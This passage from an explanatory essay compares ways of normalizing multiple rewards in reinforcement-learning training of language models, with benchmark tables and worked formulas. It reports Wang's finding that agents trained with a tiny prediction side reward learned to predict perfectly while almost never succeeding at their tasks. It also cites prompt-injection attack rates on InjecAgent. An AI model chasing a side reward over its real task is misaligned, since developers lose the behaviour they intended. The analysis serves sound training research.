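Each reward has a correlation of 1 with itself, so three uncorrelated rewards give a divisor of √3, or 1.73. If two are identical, the divisor is √5, or 2.24, and if all three are identical, it is 3. Updates therefore shrink on prompts where the rewards repeat one another.

On any one prompt, CorrGRPO divides every advantage by the same number, so a duplicated reward still counts twice when training compares answers. The rewards also keep the scales the developer gave them. The table shows the average share of programs that passed all tests on four benchmarks.

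| Parameters | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO also raised average tool-calling scores by 1.8 to 2.7 points over GRPO for three models. On InjecAgent, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, it cut the attack success rate for a 7-billion-parameter model from 13.5 to 6.2 per cent.

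CorrGRPO's gains may have little to do with correlation, because the method also restores the differences in stakes that GRPO removes. Its divisor is 1 for a single reward, so it only subtracts the mean, and for several rewards the divisor doesn't depend on how widely they vary. A prompt where answers differ trivially therefore gets a small update. The main comparisons don't include a version that only subtracts the mean, which would show how much of the improvement comes from restoring these differences.

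A more thorough approach is whitening, which turns the normalized rewards into uncorrelated mixtures, each as close as possible to one of the originals, before adding them. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, used it at the Chinese company Meituan to train the LongCat-Flash model. If two of three equally weighted rewards are almost identical, whitening changes the rewards' correlations with the total from 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45 to 0.82, 0.82 and 0.58, which reduces the double counting but doesn't end it. With two equally weighted rewards, whitening only rescales their sum. Three of the four kinds of task at Meituan had two rewards, so for these whitening could change how much one kind of task counted relative to another, but not which answers training favoured.

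In a trial on a smaller model, adding whitening to GDPO raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 78.6 to 81.3. On LongCat-Flash itself, the full method beat GRPO on 12 of 14 benchmarks. But that method also limits the effect of outliers, and Bai and colleagues report no GDPO run at that scale, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of whitening.

With unequal weights, whitening can turn a reward into a penalty. Olaleye and colleagues prove that if two rewards have weights a and b, the one with the smaller weight changes sign when their correlation is above

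2ab / (a² + b²)

Whitening, which rescales rewards and removes the correlation between them, can turn a positive weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the smaller weight when the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with one reward for a correct answer and another for a correct answer in the required format, the correlation was about 0.98 early in training, and whitening changed the weights from 1 and 0.3 to 2.94 and −2.01. The average format reward then fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. Under GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, accuracy and the format reward both improved. If whitening were applied to moral theories, a person with 77 per cent credence in one theory and 23 per cent in a near copy of it would count the second theory's values against the options it favours.

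### Rewards with different priorities

Giving each theory equal influence suits a person unsure which moral theory is true, but a developer usually knows that correctness matters more than tidiness. If the developer expresses this by scoring correctness out of 10 and tidiness out of 0.1, normalizing each reward removes the difference. Weighting the normalized rewards can restore it in principle, but lowering the weight of a reward that is easy to earn may change the model's behaviour very little, as Liu and colleagues found with a length reward.

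Even GRPO, which adds rewards before normalizing them, can erase a priority. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, an independent researcher's study, trained agents on simulated household tasks. Success earned 10 points. Agents also earned a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next, worth at most 0.1 over a whole attempt. Let λ be the size of this side reward and s an agent's score for prediction. When every attempt at a task fails, the attempts differ almost only in λs, and the advantage is

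A = λ(s − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so lowering λ doesn't weaken the side reward's effect. Runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 had similarly large advantages, and all ended with success rates of 1 per cent or less. Eleven runs collapsed in total. On the household tasks, the agents ended up predicting with near-perfect accuracy but almost never succeeding. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success rates returned to the level of agents trained without the side reward.

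This limits the argument about step size. If the only reward is 0 or 1, a group in which every attempt fails has no variance and no effect on training. A tiny side reward gives that group a spread, which the division then magnifies. GDPO should be less affected if the developer expresses the priority as a weight, because it applies the weights after dividing within each group. A small weight then keeps the update small, as long as other prompts in the batch have both successes and failures.

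Verma, who wrote the practitioner's book, reports that an attempt to normalize rewards separately failed four times. The method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, shares the abbreviation GDPO with NVIDIA's method, but Verma distinguishes the two. A 4-billion-parameter agent learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its five rewards covered correctness, support from sources, cost, redundant searches and a penalty on actions.

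| Version | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five rewards, normalized separately | Failed, best score not measured |
| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Crashed or unstable, best score not measured |
| G3 | Strategy rewards that depend on correctness | No learning, ran out of memory near step 213 |
| G4 | Rewards within a budget | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma blames correlations between the rewards, since an agent that searches well finds better support but scores lower on economy. Suppose, as an invented example, that all five normalized rewards have equal weight, and that correctness has a correlation of 0.5 with support and −0.5 with each of the three rewards for economy. The covariance of correctness with the sum is then 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so training would not push the agent towards correct answers.

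The records are too incomplete to establish this explanation. Verma publishes summaries of the logs, two of the four versions have no measured score, and a memory failure cut short a third. The system that beat them added the five rewards first and made the side rewards depend on correctness. Its results were also uncertain. It scored 66.7 per cent when Verma tested about 36 questions from one set, but 44.0 and 55.6 per cent in later tests with 500 questions. Wang's experiments are much better evidence that normalization can override a designer's priorities.

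### Choosing the statistics and weights

If a reward varies more between answers on some prompts because more is at stake there, its standard deviation should be computed over a whole batch or a fixed dataset. The mean can still be computed for each prompt. Olaleye and colleagues computed both over the batch, which tends to give every answer to an easy prompt a positive advantage. With two rewards and no whitening, their version averaged a training reward of 0.965, compared with 0.986 for GDPO. For exact rewards of 0 or 1, Ge and colleagues' results favour dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation, at least in small models.

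A developer normalizing a learned reward needs to estimate its error before deciding what to divide by. One way is to score answers that people consider equally good and measure how much the scores differ. If the scores for a prompt's answers differ by no more than that, the prompt provides little useful training signal, and leaving it out is safer than magnifying the differences.

Olaleye and colleagues suggest logging the rewards for a few dozen steps before training and checking their correlations. Nearly duplicate rewards should be merged or share one weight, just as two versions of a moral theory share one credence. Whitening is a poor substitute for this when the weights differ.

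When one goal takes priority, the rewards for the others can depend on it. Bai and colleagues reduced the length reward whenever an answer scored below 0.5 on its main task, so that brevity could not make up for failure. Verma arrived at the same rule after the four failed versions. A developer who knows how much one goal matters relative to another, for instance that one failed test is as bad as 200 unnecessary words, can build that ratio into the rewards and avoid any normalization that would change it.
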